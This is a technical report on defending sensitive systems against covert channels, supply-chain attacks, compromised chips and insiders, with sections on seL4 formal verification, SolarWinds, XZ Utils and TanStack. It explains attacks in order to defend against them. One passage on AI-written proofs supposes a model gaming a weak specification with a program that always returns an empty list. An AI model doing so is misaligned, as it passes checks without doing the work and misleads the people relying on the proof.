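SPECTER matters only in a fairly unusual workplace, where the owner monitors files copied over USB but lets staff charge their phones from sensitive computers. Supplying wall chargers and banning staff from plugging phones into the computers would stop the version of the attack that uses a phone. A user might notice that the mouse keeps cutting out, so an attacker would probably wait until the room was empty and watch through a camera.

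Many experiments have demonstrated such channels, but there is much less evidence that attackers use them. ESET confirmed no case among the 17 espionage toolkits it examined. Secret operations may have gone unnoticed, especially since sound leaves no record on a network or drive. But attackers usually have an easier option, because the USB drive that brought their malware in can also carry out gigabytes of stolen files if the drive regularly goes back out. Covert channels become more attractive once the owner controls the drives and installs a diode that only lets data in.

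### How long a leak takes

The rate of a channel tells an owner little until they compare it with the size of the secret. The time a leak takes is the number of bits divided by the rate:

time = bits / rate

The pump readings could carry at most 10 bits a second. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 26 seconds, and a 10-megabyte file, or 80 million bits, would take about 93 days.

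The next table applies the formula to SmartAttack, SPECTER and five earlier experiments whose rates Choi and colleagues collected. It uses the highest rate reported for each.

| Signal | Bits per second | 256-bit key | 10 MB file |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Processor heat (BitWhisper) | 0.002 | 32 hours | 1,100 years |
| USB power control (SPECTER) | 1 | 4 minutes | 2.5 years |
| Processor's magnetic field (MAGNETO) | 5 | 51 seconds | 185 days |
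| Sound to a watch (SmartAttack) | 50 | 5 seconds | 19 days |
| Sound between speakers (MOSQUITO) | 166 | 1.5 seconds | 5.6 days |
| Radio from USB data (USBee) | 640 | 0.4 seconds | 35 hours |
| Current in mains wiring (PowerHammer) | 1,000 | 0.3 seconds | 22 hours |

These times are optimistic for the attacker. The laboratories used different distances and equipment, and some bits must mark the start of a message or help catch errors. In SmartAttack, these bits take up more than a quarter of each message. But even if every channel took ten times as long, all but the heat channel could send the key within an hour.

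A rate limit therefore protects large secrets but does little for small ones. It can keep an attacker from copying a database of satellite images or AI model weights, which are far larger than 10 megabytes, but it won't protect a password. An attacker can also copy only the most valuable page of a long document.

### How slow is slow enough?

In 1985 the Orange Book, the old American evaluation scheme, classed a covert channel of more than 100 bits a second as fast, because many computer terminals of the time ran at about that speed. It listed channels slower than 1 bit a second as acceptable in most settings, but recommended that systems be able to record the use of any channel that might exceed 1 bit every ten seconds.

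The Orange Book mainly dealt with leaks between programs that share one computer. For example, a program with access to secrets can keep the disk busy or leave it idle, and another program can read the pattern from delays in its own disk access. The same formula applies to these channels as to sound or heat. At the "acceptable" rate of 1 bit a second, malware can send 86,400 bits in a day, or about 1,800 words of plain text. A 256-bit key takes just over four minutes. The rate was generous even by the standards of 1985, when the usual US government encryption key had 56 bits and would have leaked in under a minute.

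The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security asks organisations that need protection from covert channels to look for them, estimate the highest rate at which each can carry data, and reduce that rate to a limit they set themselves. It warns that removing the channels completely, especially those that depend on timing, usually slows the system down a great deal. It also describes measuring the rates where the system runs, because they may differ greatly from those in a laboratory.

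Noise is less effective than it seems. If a channel gets a fraction p of its bits wrong at random, an attacker with the best possible error correction can still use this fraction of the rate:

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With 12.5% of the bits wrong, about 46% of the channel's rate remains. If a defender jams a channel of 50 bits a second until 40% of the bits are wrong, about 3% of the rate remains, or 1.5 bits a second, and a key can still leak in about three minutes. The rate falls to zero only when half of the bits are wrong. Practical codes achieve less than these rates, but a defender who hears mostly noise can't conclude that the channel is closed.

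Removing the transmitter or the receiver is more reliable. Guri considers physically removing or disabling speakers and microphones highly effective against sound. He also discusses detectors and jamming. Detectors can raise false alarms because motion sensors and industrial machines also produce ultrasound, and jamming may disturb medical equipment. A ban on smartwatches is easier to state than to enforce, but it matters because zoning relies on the receiver being outside the restricted area, and an employee can wear an infected watch right up to the computer.

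The owner can replace a small secret, such as an encryption key, before a slow channel leaks all of it. If a 256-bit key is replaced every hour, a channel must carry more than 0.07 bits a second to send the whole key in time. The owner needs a wide margin, though, because an attacker who has received 200 of the bits can find the other 56 by trying every combination. Even after it is replaced, a stolen key can decrypt messages that the attacker recorded while it was in use.

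A better design keeps the key in a separate hardware device that encrypts and decrypts data but never gives the key to the computer. Malware can use the device to decrypt files for as long as the malware stays on the computer, but it then has to leak the decrypted files instead of the key. The files are usually much larger and take correspondingly longer to send.

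## Building a small core whose correctness can be proved

The converters, checkers and gateways that control transfers all run on an operating system, and a flaw there can defeat all of them. Mainstream operating systems have tens of millions of lines of code. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a system of 20 million lines would have 20,000 to 60,000 bugs. Testing can find many of them but can't show that none remain.

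Builders of high-assurance systems shrink the trusted computing base to a core of roughly 10,000 lines of code. They prove that the core does what its specification requires and use it to confine all the other software. This kind of mathematical proof, with a computer checking every step, is called formal verification.

The core has to be small because, according to Heiser, the effort of verifying it grows with the square of the specification's size. A specification twice as long takes about four times the work. Splitting a system into modules reduces the work, but only if the modules don't depend much on each other.

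### Separation kernels

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. A separation kernel is a very small kernel whose main task is to keep the programs on one machine apart. The computer scientist John Rushby proposed the idea in 1981. The kernel should make one computer behave like several separate ones, connected only by the channels the designer chose.

seL4, the best-known verified kernel, can do this job. It is a microkernel, which means that file systems, networking and device drivers run outside it as ordinary programs. Each program holds capabilities, which are tokens that it cannot forge. A capability names one object, such as a block of memory or a channel to another program, and the actions that its holder may take. A program without a capability for an object cannot touch that object.

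Suppose a drone's computer runs a radio driver, a program that checks the signatures on incoming commands, and a program that steers. The designer gives the radio driver a channel to the command checker and nothing else. Only the checker has a channel to the steering program. An attack through the radio might then go like this:

1. The attacker sends a malformed packet that exploits a flaw in the radio driver and takes control of it.
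2. The driver tries to overwrite the steering program's memory. The processor refuses, because the kernel has given the driver no access to that memory.
3. The driver tries to send the steering program a message. The kernel refuses, because the driver has no capability for that channel.
4. The driver sends a forged command to the checker, which rejects it because the signature is wrong.

The attacker can still throw away genuine commands, so the drone needs a safe response to losing contact, such as flying home. A flaw in the command checker would also let the attacker through. But the designer now only has to get the kernel, the checker and the steering program right, rather than every program on the drone.

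If a system's components aren't separated, an attacker can use one weak component to take over the whole system. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration in which hackers got into a quadcopter through an unpatched flaw in its video camera, overwrote the encryption keys that protected its link to the ground, and flew it back to their own base.

Small size alone doesn't make a kernel sound. Heiser points to critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems built on microkernels.

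### How the seL4 proof works

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) reported in *seL4* what they believed was the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel does exactly what its specification describes. They built the proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks proofs.

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does, but not how. For example, it allows the scheduler, which decides which program runs next, to pick any program that is ready or to leave the processor idle. The executable specification describes how each operation works. In it, the scheduler searches a set of queues, starting with the highest priority. The C code is the kernel itself, and it implements that search with pointers and arrays.

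Klein and colleagues proved that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it never does anything the higher one forbids. Let s be a state of the C program, σ a state of the specification, and R(s, σ) the statement that the two match. For every step the kernel can take, they showed:

if R(s, σ) holds and the code can go from s to s′, then the specification can go from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds.

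If the two start in matching states, they match after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. In the model, user programs can do anything the hardware and kernel allow, so the proof covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

Most of the work went into proving invariants, which are facts that must stay true throughout. For example, the scheduler's queues duplicate information that the kernel stores elsewhere, so Klein and colleagues had to prove that the copies always agree. Code anywhere in the kernel could break an invariant by changing the wrong memory, so they had to prove each one for the whole kernel, not just the scheduler. They proved more than 150 in all.

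If the proof's assumptions hold, the kernel therefore never crashes, enters an infinite loop or follows an invalid pointer, whatever a program sends it. Later proofs show that the specification can enforce confidentiality, integrity and availability, and these results also apply to the code.

The 2009 proof covered the C code but assumed that the compiler, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, was correct. The seL4 team has since added an automatic check that compares the compiled program with the meaning of the C code as defined in the proof. On supported processors, a compiler bug can no longer invalidate the result unnoticed.

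### Lines of proof and years of work

Klein and colleagues gave these figures for the original kernel:

| Part | Lines | Effort |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 4 person-months |
| Prototype in the language Haskell | 5,700 | 2 person-years |
| C code | 8,700 | 2 person-months |
| Proof from abstract to executable specification | 110,000 | 8 person-years |
| Proof from executable specification to C | 55,000 | under 3 person-years |

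The team generated the executable specification automatically from the prototype. Building general tools and libraries took another 9 person-years and brought the whole proof to 200,000 lines, or about 23 for each line of C. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counts only 7,500 lines of the C as verified, because the proof did not cover the start-up code.

Student projects and work on another type of processor had turned up 16 defects in the C code before the second proof began. The proof then uncovered 144 more. Many were typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification, but Klein and colleagues say they were often serious enough to crash the kernel or open a security hole. The comparison overstates the advantage of proof a little, since the first 16 came from ordinary use rather than a search for flaws. Still, it suggests that even a small, carefully designed program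 can contain many undetected defects.

seL4 now has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code and well over a million lines of proof, which cover several types of processor. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News* reports that the security proofs for 64-bit Arm processors were finished in 2026. So was the basic correctness proof, on RISC-V processors, for a version that guarantees urgent tasks their share of processor time. Heiser lists uses in aircraft communications, national security systems and electric cars made by NIO.

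### When an assumption fails

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the proofs take for granted. An owner has to check each item by other means.

The proofs assume that the hardware works as described. An attacker can break this assumption by swapping the chip or by using Rowhammer, a technique that flips bits in memory by repeatedly reading nearby memory. Either attack can change the kernel's own data, after which none of the theorems apply.

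The proofs also assume that about 1,200 lines of start-up code leave the kernel in a correct initial state. If that code mistakenly gives the radio driver a capability for the steering program's memory, the kernel will let the driver access that memory.

Some devices can write to memory without going through the processor's access checks. A network card does this to deliver packets quickly. Its driver gives it an address, and the card writes there. An attacker who takes over the driver can give the card the kernel's address and make it overwrite the kernel. Many computers have an IOMMU, which limits the memory each device can reach. But the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* notes that no verified version of seL4 accounts for the IOMMU. The owner therefore has to verify the drivers of such devices or rely on unproved code to control the IOMMU.

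Timing matters only for secrecy. Programs that share a processor also share its caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. One program can signal to another through a cache, much as it could through a shared disk. The confidentiality proof doesn't cover such covert channels. Clearing the caches when switching between programs would help. But Sison (2026) cites tests of x86 and Arm processors that had no instruction for clearing many of their internal stores, so software could not close some of the channels on those chips.

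The proofs also apply only when seL4 runs on one processor core. A product that runs it on four cores is using a kernel that nobody has fully verified.

In July 2026 one of the assumptions turned out to be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) describes a flaw, present in every earlier version, that let a program crash the kernel on some 32-bit Arm systems by requesting cache maintenance on a block of memory that was no longer in use. The program needed several capabilities that the usual tools for building seL4 systems don't give to components. Verified versions had the flaw too, because the proof that the kernel can't crash, though valid, assumed that cache maintenance was harmless.

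The same release fixed a worse flaw, which could let an attacker run code with the kernel's full rights. It affected only unverified versions for x86 processors. A supplier who advertises a product as "built on seL4" should therefore be able to name the exact configuration, show that it is verified, and explain how the product meets each assumption.

The next release focused on auditing code that the proofs do not cover. Anthropic reported several of the problems the release fixed, but the announcement gives no details of how Anthropic found them.

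### DARPA's trials on a quadcopter and a helicopter

DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS) tested whether a vehicle built this way would withstand expert attackers. The researchers developed their methods on a quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

The red team, the people asked to attack the system, came from the research firm Draper and the security-testing firm AIS, according to Aviation Today (2016). They attacked the vehicles at the start of the programme and again after each of three 18-month phases. Fisher says in *Formal Methods at Scale* that they had all the relevant documents and source code. This made the trials much more demanding than a test in which attackers first have to work out how the system works.

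Boeing's engineers believed the original Little Bird was immune to cyber attack. DARPA reports that the red team quickly got into its computer system, moved from there to the flight-control computer, and took control of everything. After the rebuild, the red team had six weeks to attack it and could not take control.

The rebuilt vehicles followed the pattern of the drone example. Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* explains that the quadcopter had one board for flying and another for the mission. The mission board ran seL4, with separate components for critical tasks such as communicating with the ground. Less important software ran on ordinary Linux inside a virtual machine, where a break-in would do limited harm. The Little Bird's mission computer also ran seL4.

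In a later flight test, engineers attacked the Little Bird in the air with rogue camera software and with a virus from a USB stick inserted during maintenance. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the attacks compromised some subsystems but that the helicopter continued to fly safely, which means the design contained the malware but did not keep it out.

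HACMS is the best public evidence that this approach works on a real vehicle, because it tested the Little Bird before and after the changes. But Cofer (2018) describes several changes made together, including a formal model of the architecture, languages that prevent whole classes of mistakes, and tools that built the final system automatically from the model, so the tests can't show how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The six-week trial was also short compared with the time an intelligence agency might spend on a military helicopter. DARPA invited hackers at DEF CON to try again in 2021, under the name "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded. That adds a little evidence, but a conference contest is a weaker test of resistance to patient attackers than the six-week trial.

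### Looking for bugs in verified software

Other researchers have gone looking for bugs in verified programs, and found them mostly outside the verified parts.

The testing tool Csmith generates random but valid C programs. Its users compile each program with several compilers and compare the outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

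One of these was CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the program it was given. The team found errors in CompCert's unproved front end, which reads the C code. They also found that its model of the PowerPC processor omitted the 16-bit limit on a number in one instruction, so CompCert could produce that instruction with a number that didn't fit.

Testing found no errors in the middle of the CompCert compiler, the part its proof covers. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reproduces a passage reporting that by early 2011, after about six CPU-years of trying, the team could no longer make the development version produce wrong code. These results are strong evidence for the proof, because the same tool found bugs in the middle of every other compiler it was tried on.

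In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and three co-authors published *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. A distributed system spreads its work over several computers, which have to agree even when messages get lost. The team examined three verified research systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, and found 16 bugs by reading code and testing. Eleven were in the layer that connects the verified program to the network, disk and operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no mistakes in the protocols that the proofs covered.

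Such a connecting layer can easily break a correct program. If the proof assumes that messages arrive whole, but the unproved code cuts off long messages, the verified program will correctly process incomplete data. Fonseca's team built a testing tool for these boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. An owner with a limited testing budget should spend much of it on these boundaries.

### Checking pointers in hardware

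A separation kernel confines a hijacked program but doesn't prevent the hijacking. CHERI, a processor design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, adds protection inside each program.

In C, a pointer is a number that identifies a location in memory, and a program can turn almost any number into a pointer. CHERI replaces pointers with hardware capabilities, which also record where the permitted memory begins and ends and whether the program may read, write or run it. A hidden tag marks each valid capability. If a program alters a capability as though it were ordinary data, the processor clears the tag and blocks any later attempt to access memory through that capability.

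Suppose a radio driver sets aside 100 bytes for a packet and an attacker sends 120. On an ordinary processor, the last 20 bytes may overwrite whatever comes next in memory. A CHERI processor stops the driver when it tries to write byte 101. The attacker can still crash the driver but can't use this flaw to take control of it.

Microsoft's security team estimated in 2020 that CHERI, combined with other protections, would have blocked at least two-thirds of the memory-safety flaws reported to Microsoft in 2019. Like a memory-safe language, CHERI would not stop other kinds of flaw. It also doubles the size of each pointer, and owners have to recompile their software and sometimes change it.

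Arm made a prototype CHERI processor, Morello, for researchers in 2022. By 2025 small companies were offering CHERI designs for embedded devices, and the organization that maintains the open RISC-V processor standard was drafting an official version of CHERI. A buyer in 2026 might find CHERI in a microcontroller, but probably not in an ordinary laptop, phone or server. Rewriting exposed code in a memory-safe language is a more practical way to get much of the same protection on existing machines.

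### Is proof worth the cost?

The proof specific to seL4 took 11 person-years for 8,700 lines of C, or more than two hours of work per line, which few programs could justify. Klein and colleagues estimated that a second kernel would need only about 8 person-years for code and proof together, twice their estimate for ordinary development. They also used an industry rule of thumb to put the cost of a high-level Common Criteria evaluation of seL4, which would give less assurance than the proof, at $87 million. These estimates come from people who favour proof, but thousands of products can use the same kernel and benefit from the work of proving it once.

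Changing verified code may be a bigger problem than verifying it the first time. Adding a simple operation to seL4 took a day of programming and less than a week of proof. But one improvement to how programs reply to messages took about a person-year to verify again, even though it affected under 5% of the code, because facts that the rest of the proof relied on were no longer true. An owner who needs an urgent change may have to choose between waiting for the new proof and running an unverified version.

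seL4 also takes a lot of work to use. It comes without a file system or device drivers, and Heiser says most successful deployments involved either its creators or several graduates of their university. He calls it "the assembly language of OSes". Newer systems built on top of it, such as his group's LionsOS, are meant to remove much of this work.

AI might reduce the cost of proof more than any of these. Proof is an unusually safe task to give to an AI model because a small checking program can reject every invalid step. The owner doesn't have to trust the model, or even understand the proof. The checker also has to reject unproved steps, which Isabelle lets a writer mark with the word "sorry". The seL4 team removed the last "sorry" from its proof on 29 July 2009.

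Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues tested general-purpose models in *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (2025). Each task gave a model a formal specification and asked for a program with a proof that the program met it. The success rate was 82% in Dafny, a language whose tools find much of the proof automatically, but only 27% in Lean, where the model has to supply more of it. Models have improved a lot since then, so these scores probably understate what current ones can do. But the tasks were far smaller than a kernel with 150 connected invariants.

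By 2026, companies that sell verified systems were counting on this help. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, which builds an operating system on seL4, writes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that AI "is rapidly lowering the barrier to entry". He has a product to sell, and the abstract gives no measurements to support the claim.

Even if proofs became easier to produce, the specification would remain the weak point. Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it. A model rewarded for finding proofs could easily produce such a program, and the checker would accept it. Letting the model write the specification as well doesn't solve the problem. On VERINA, another 2025 benchmark, the best model wrote a correct and complete specification for only about half of a set of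 small programs.

Klein and colleagues concede that their proof can't guarantee that the specification describes what users expect. They argue that people can check the specification more easily than the C code, because it is about a third the size and deals with simpler ideas. People can also prove that it has particular properties, as the seL4 team did for confidentiality. This is a good answer for a kernel, whose job is to keep programs apart and pass messages between them. It is weaker for a whole drone or power station, where much of what the owner wants is hard to write down. If someone steals the operator's signing key, the drone's command checker will accept the thief's orders and seL4 will deliver them, without either violating its specification.

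## Trusting suppliers, build tools and insiders

An air gap and a verified kernel protect a system that was sound to begin with. An attacker can get around both by altering a product before the owner buys it, so that the owner installs the malware with the product, or by recruiting someone who works inside the organization.

### Clean source code and a corrupt compiler

An owner who distrusts a supplier can ask to read the source code, the form in which people write programs. But a computer runs the machine instructions that a compiler makes from that source. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, showed how an attacker can leave the source clean and hide malware in the compiler. Ken Thompson was a co-creator of Unix. His attack works because programmers wrote the Unix C compiler in C, so they use each version of the compiler to build the next:

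1. The attacker adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the Unix login program. Whenever the compiler builds that program, it adds a secret password that works for every account.
2. Anyone who read the compiler's source would notice this. The attacker therefore adds more code, which recognises the compiler itself and inserts both additions into it.
3. The attacker builds the compiler from the altered source and installs it as the official version.
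4. The attacker deletes both additions from the source. The installed compiler puts them back whenever someone uses it to build a new compiler.

Reading the source code of the compiler or the login program no longer reveals the trick, and recompiling them doesn't remove it, because the corrupt compiler does the recompiling. Thompson warned that such a trick would be almost impossible to find in microcode, the lowest-level instructions inside a processor.

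Paul Karger and Roger Schell had described the idea in 1974, in a security review for the US Air Force. Thompson carried it out at Bell Labs. Wheeler (2010), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, writes that nobody ever detected it, but according to thaliaarchi's notes in *Trusting Trust*, a colleague noticed that the compiler grew by one byte every time it compiled itself.

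### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler's dissertation develops a test for such attacks from an idea that Henry Spencer posted online in 1998. Suppose an owner has a suspect compiler, A, and its supposed source code, s. In the simplest case, A's maker used an earlier copy of A to compile s. The owner also needs an unrelated compiler, T.

1. Compile s with A. The result should be an exact copy of A. If it isn't, the owner doesn't yet know how the maker built A.
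2. Compile s with T, and call the result B.
3. Compile s with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

A and B contain different machine instructions because different compilers produced them. But both should behave as s describes, so they should produce the same compiler when given s as input, just as two makes of calculator both give 4 for 2 + 2. If A contains Thompson's additions, C will differ from A, because T never put those additions into B.

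The test assumes that T has no hidden code that affects the result. T can be slow, and can even contain malware that doesn't affect these compilations. A verified compiler would be a good choice for T. The owner also has to trust the program that compares the files and the machine that runs it. T must support every language feature that s uses, and the compiler must be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input.

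Wheeler proved that the method works under these assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a deliberately corrupted one and GCC, which builds much of the software for Linux. He found that even step 1 often fails in practice, because organisations don't record enough about how they built their programs. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove an attack.

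A match shows only that the executable A corresponds to the source code s. Someone still has to read s to check that it is harmless, although that is much easier than reading machine instructions. To escape the test, an attacker has to corrupt A and every compiler T that anyone might use, so repeating the test with different compilers adds confidence.

### SolarWinds

Attackers who get into the machine that builds a product can add a backdoor (a hidden way in) without anything as elegant as Thompson's compiler. SolarWinds made Orion, a program that many companies and US government agencies used to manage their networks. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT* describes malware that attackers put on SolarWinds' build server. The malware checked every second whether a build was running. When Orion was being built, it replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, and restored the original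 after the build finished. Before replacing the file, it checked that the original was the version it expected, to avoid causing an error that developers would investigate.

SolarWinds then signed the finished program as usual, and customers' computers accepted it. The signature correctly showed that the program came from SolarWinds, but SolarWinds did not know what was in it.

According to Krebs on Security (2021), the attackers tried out harmless code in an October 2019 update and were inserting the real backdoor by February 2020. Vumetric's *Sunspot malware used to insert backdoor into SolarWinds product* (2021) reports SolarWinds' estimate that up to 18,000 customers received the backdoor. The attackers sent further malware to only a few hundred, according to SecurityWeek. The security company FireEye found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a break-in at the company itself.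 It had noticed the break-in after somebody registered a new phone to an employee's account. SC Media reports that SolarWinds had already received two support inquiries that, in hindsight, seem to have been related to the backdoor.

A second build on a separate, clean machine would probably have exposed the backdoor, because the two programs would have differed. This comparison requires a reproducible build, in which the same source and tools always produce exactly the same file. Many programs come out different each time for ordinary reasons, such as a compiler that writes the current time into its output.

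### XZ Utils

XZ Utils is a compression program that most Linux systems include. Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it for about two years and became a maintainer, one of the people who run the project. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

Freund (2024) explains in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that most of the backdoor was in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. The line that activated it was only in the release archive, the bundle of source code that Linux distributions usually download. Such archives normally contain some generated files that the repository lacks, so the difference did not look suspicious. Checking the archive's signature would not have helped. Liguori (2024) argued in *Re*,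 a reply to Freund, that the attacker clearly had the signing key.

Andres Freund, a database developer, found the backdoor largely by luck. He noticed that SSH logins were using a lot of processor time and that a memory-checking tool was reporting errors. In his test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the backdoor and 0.3 seconds without it. The backdoor was designed to stay inactive under some debugging tools so that developers like him would be less likely to detect it. When he found it, most of the distributions that had adopted the new version had put it only in pre-release systems.

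Reproducible builds alone would have missed this attack. Everyone who started from the same archive would have built the same backdoored program, so their results would have matched. Building from the repository would have left the backdoor inactive, and comparing the archive with the repository would have revealed the extra line. Jia Tan could have put that line in the repository too, but somebody would have been more likely to read it there. When the maintainer is the attacker, the best remaining check is for a second person to review every change, including changes to test files.

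### TanStack

In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of packages from TanStack, a family of free packages for building websites. These versions had valid signed provenance, a record of which source and build service produced a file. One TanStack package is downloaded more than 12 million times a week, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*.

SLSA (2026), a project that sets standards for protecting software builds, traces the attack:

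1. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, as any stranger may. A badly configured automatic check ran the attacker's code with the project's own privileges.
2. That code put malicious files in a cache, a store of parts that later builds reuse.
3. The next official release build took the files from the cache and ran them. They copied a short-lived publishing token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the attacker's packages.

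Linsley (2026), in *Postmortem*, reports that an attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages within six minutes, and that an outside researcher detected them within 20 minutes. The packages' provenance records correctly listed TanStack's repository and release procedure, because TanStack's own build system had been running the attacker's code.

Some reports described the packages as having provenance at SLSA's Build Level 3. The SLSA project says the build system met only Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and an authenticated record. Level 3 also requires that one build cannot poison another's cache or reach the signing secrets. The project is defending its own standard, but the attack did use the steps that those requirements are meant to prevent. A simple alert for failed builds would also have caught the attack, because both build runs that published malicious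 packages ended with the status "failure", but nobody had set one up.

The malware reached two employees' computers at OpenAI. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports no evidence that the attackers accessed user data or altered the company's software. They did take some credentials from code repositories. OpenAI replaced the certificates that identify its genuine apps because those repositories also contained them, according to The Hacker News' *TanStack Supply Chain Attack Hits Two OpenAI Employee Devices, Forces macOS Updates* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that after a similar attack in March, OpenAI had begun introducing settings that would have blocked the download, but these two computers had not yet received them.

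Even Level 3 does not help if the attacker can change the source. Provenance records where a program was built, "not whether its source was honest", the security firm CloudSEK notes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*. In September 2026, somebody with access to another project's repository changed its source, and the malicious release carried valid provenance.

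### Which checks would have worked?

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. It is most useful after someone discovers a bad component. An owner with good lists could have found every machine with the bad XZ version in minutes. But a list for the backdoored Orion would have looked normal, because the attackers changed a file that belonged there.

The table below estimates whether each check would have raised an alarm in the three cases.

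| Check | SolarWinds | XZ Utils | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's signature | No | No | No |
| Signed provenance | Probably not | Yes, if distributions had refused archives without it | No |
| Parts inventory | No | No | Possibly, since the attacker added a component |
| Reading the repository | No | Possibly | No |
| Rebuilding from the repository and comparing | Yes | Yes, among harmless differences | Yes |

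Independent rebuilding is the most effective check, provided that the build is reproducible and the attacker has not also compromised the second machine. It is also practical, since Debian, a large Linux distribution, reproduces more than 90% of its packages in tests. Buyers of closed-source software cannot rebuild it on their own, but they can ask the supplier to let a third party try.

An even easier defence is to wait before installing new releases. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) describes a malicious release of a developer kit that researchers caught after about 11 minutes. The kit was for a service that isolates AI agents, but the malware ran on developers' own computers, outside the isolation. In November 2026 an attacker sent a fake update for cPGuard, a security program, to about 2,950 servers, where it ran with full rights. The servers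 installed it over about 70 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (2026). An owner who waited until each release was a week old would probably have avoided both of these attacks and the TanStack attack. But they would still have installed the SolarWinds backdoor, and they would leave each newly announced flaw open for another week. An air-gapped system with quarterly updates already has most of this delay.

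### Chips that nobody can recompile

Hardware is harder to check than software because an owner cannot rebuild a chip and compare it with the original. An attacker could alter the design, the factory's copy of it, or the finished equipment on its way to the buyer. There is good evidence for tampering during delivery. A 2010 NSA document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes agency staff intercepting network equipment, installing hidden implants and sending it on to the customer.

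Sometimes the supplier is the attacker. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of encryption machines. Swiss neutrality helped the company sell to more than 120 countries, and the agencies had weakened many of the machines it sold.

In 2018, *Bloomberg Businessweek* claimed that spy chips had been found on Supermicro server boards. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story, and nobody has publicly produced one of the chips.

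Georg Becker and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that an attacker could sabotage a chip design by changing the electrical properties of a few transistors, without adding any wires or parts. Their change reduced the randomness of a key generator from 128 bits to 32, so an attacker would need to try only about 4 billion keys. The generator still passed its standard tests. They worked on a design rather than a manufactured chip.

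Inspection can find many larger changes. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Endres Puschner and colleagues photographed four chips with an electron microscope and compared the pictures with the designs. They found 37 of 40 deliberate differences, with about 500 false alarms. All three misses were on the most modern chip, which had the smallest features. The method needs the original design and destroys the chip.

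An owner can therefore inspect only a sample. If 1% of a large shipment is bad, a random sample of 50 chips has about a 40% chance of including a bad one. If an attacker has altered a single chip out of 10,000, the chance falls to 0.5%. Sampling is more likely to catch an attacker who corrupts the whole production line than one who targets a particular parcel. Buying ordinary stock from a shop, without saying who will use it, makes such targeting harder.

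A trusted foundry is a chip factory that a government has vetted, with cleared staff and controlled handling. It reduces the risk that someone alters a chip during manufacture, but it can't show that the design contains nothing malicious. The US defence department started its trusted foundry programme in the early 2000s with IBM as the main supplier. In 2015 IBM handed its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, whose main owner was the government of Abu Dhabi, and the department had to negotiate new safeguards. Trusted foundries also tend to lag behind the most advanced commercial factories, so buyers may have to accept slower chips.

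### People on the inside

A security clearance is a government's decision, after checking someone's background, that the person may handle secrets. Investigators look for debts, foreign ties, crimes and lies. Because they judge a person's past, they can clear someone who later becomes a spy. Aldrich Ames of the CIA started selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, long after he had been cleared, and passed lie-detector tests in 1986 and 1991.

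Other controls limit what a disloyal employee can do. One is least privilege, which means giving each person only the access their job requires. This is hard to apply to system administrators because their job seems to require access to everything. Edward Snowden had an administrator's access at the NSA when he copied its files in 2013. Afterwards, the agency's director announced a two-person rule for administrators and a plan to eliminate about 90% of their roughly 1,000 posts, mainly through automation.

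Under a two-person rule, nobody can complete a sensitive action alone. Suppose an organisation has 1,000 employees who can each copy its secrets, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being willing to steal them. The chance that at least one is willing is about 63%. If the employees work in 500 fixed pairs and copying the secrets takes both members of a pair, the chance that both members of at least one pair are willing is about 0.05%.

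That estimate is too optimistic, because a spy who can choose partners will look for a weak one, and friends may corrupt each other. More often, the second person approves things without looking. If that happens half the time, a single insider has a 50% chance of succeeding on the first attempt.

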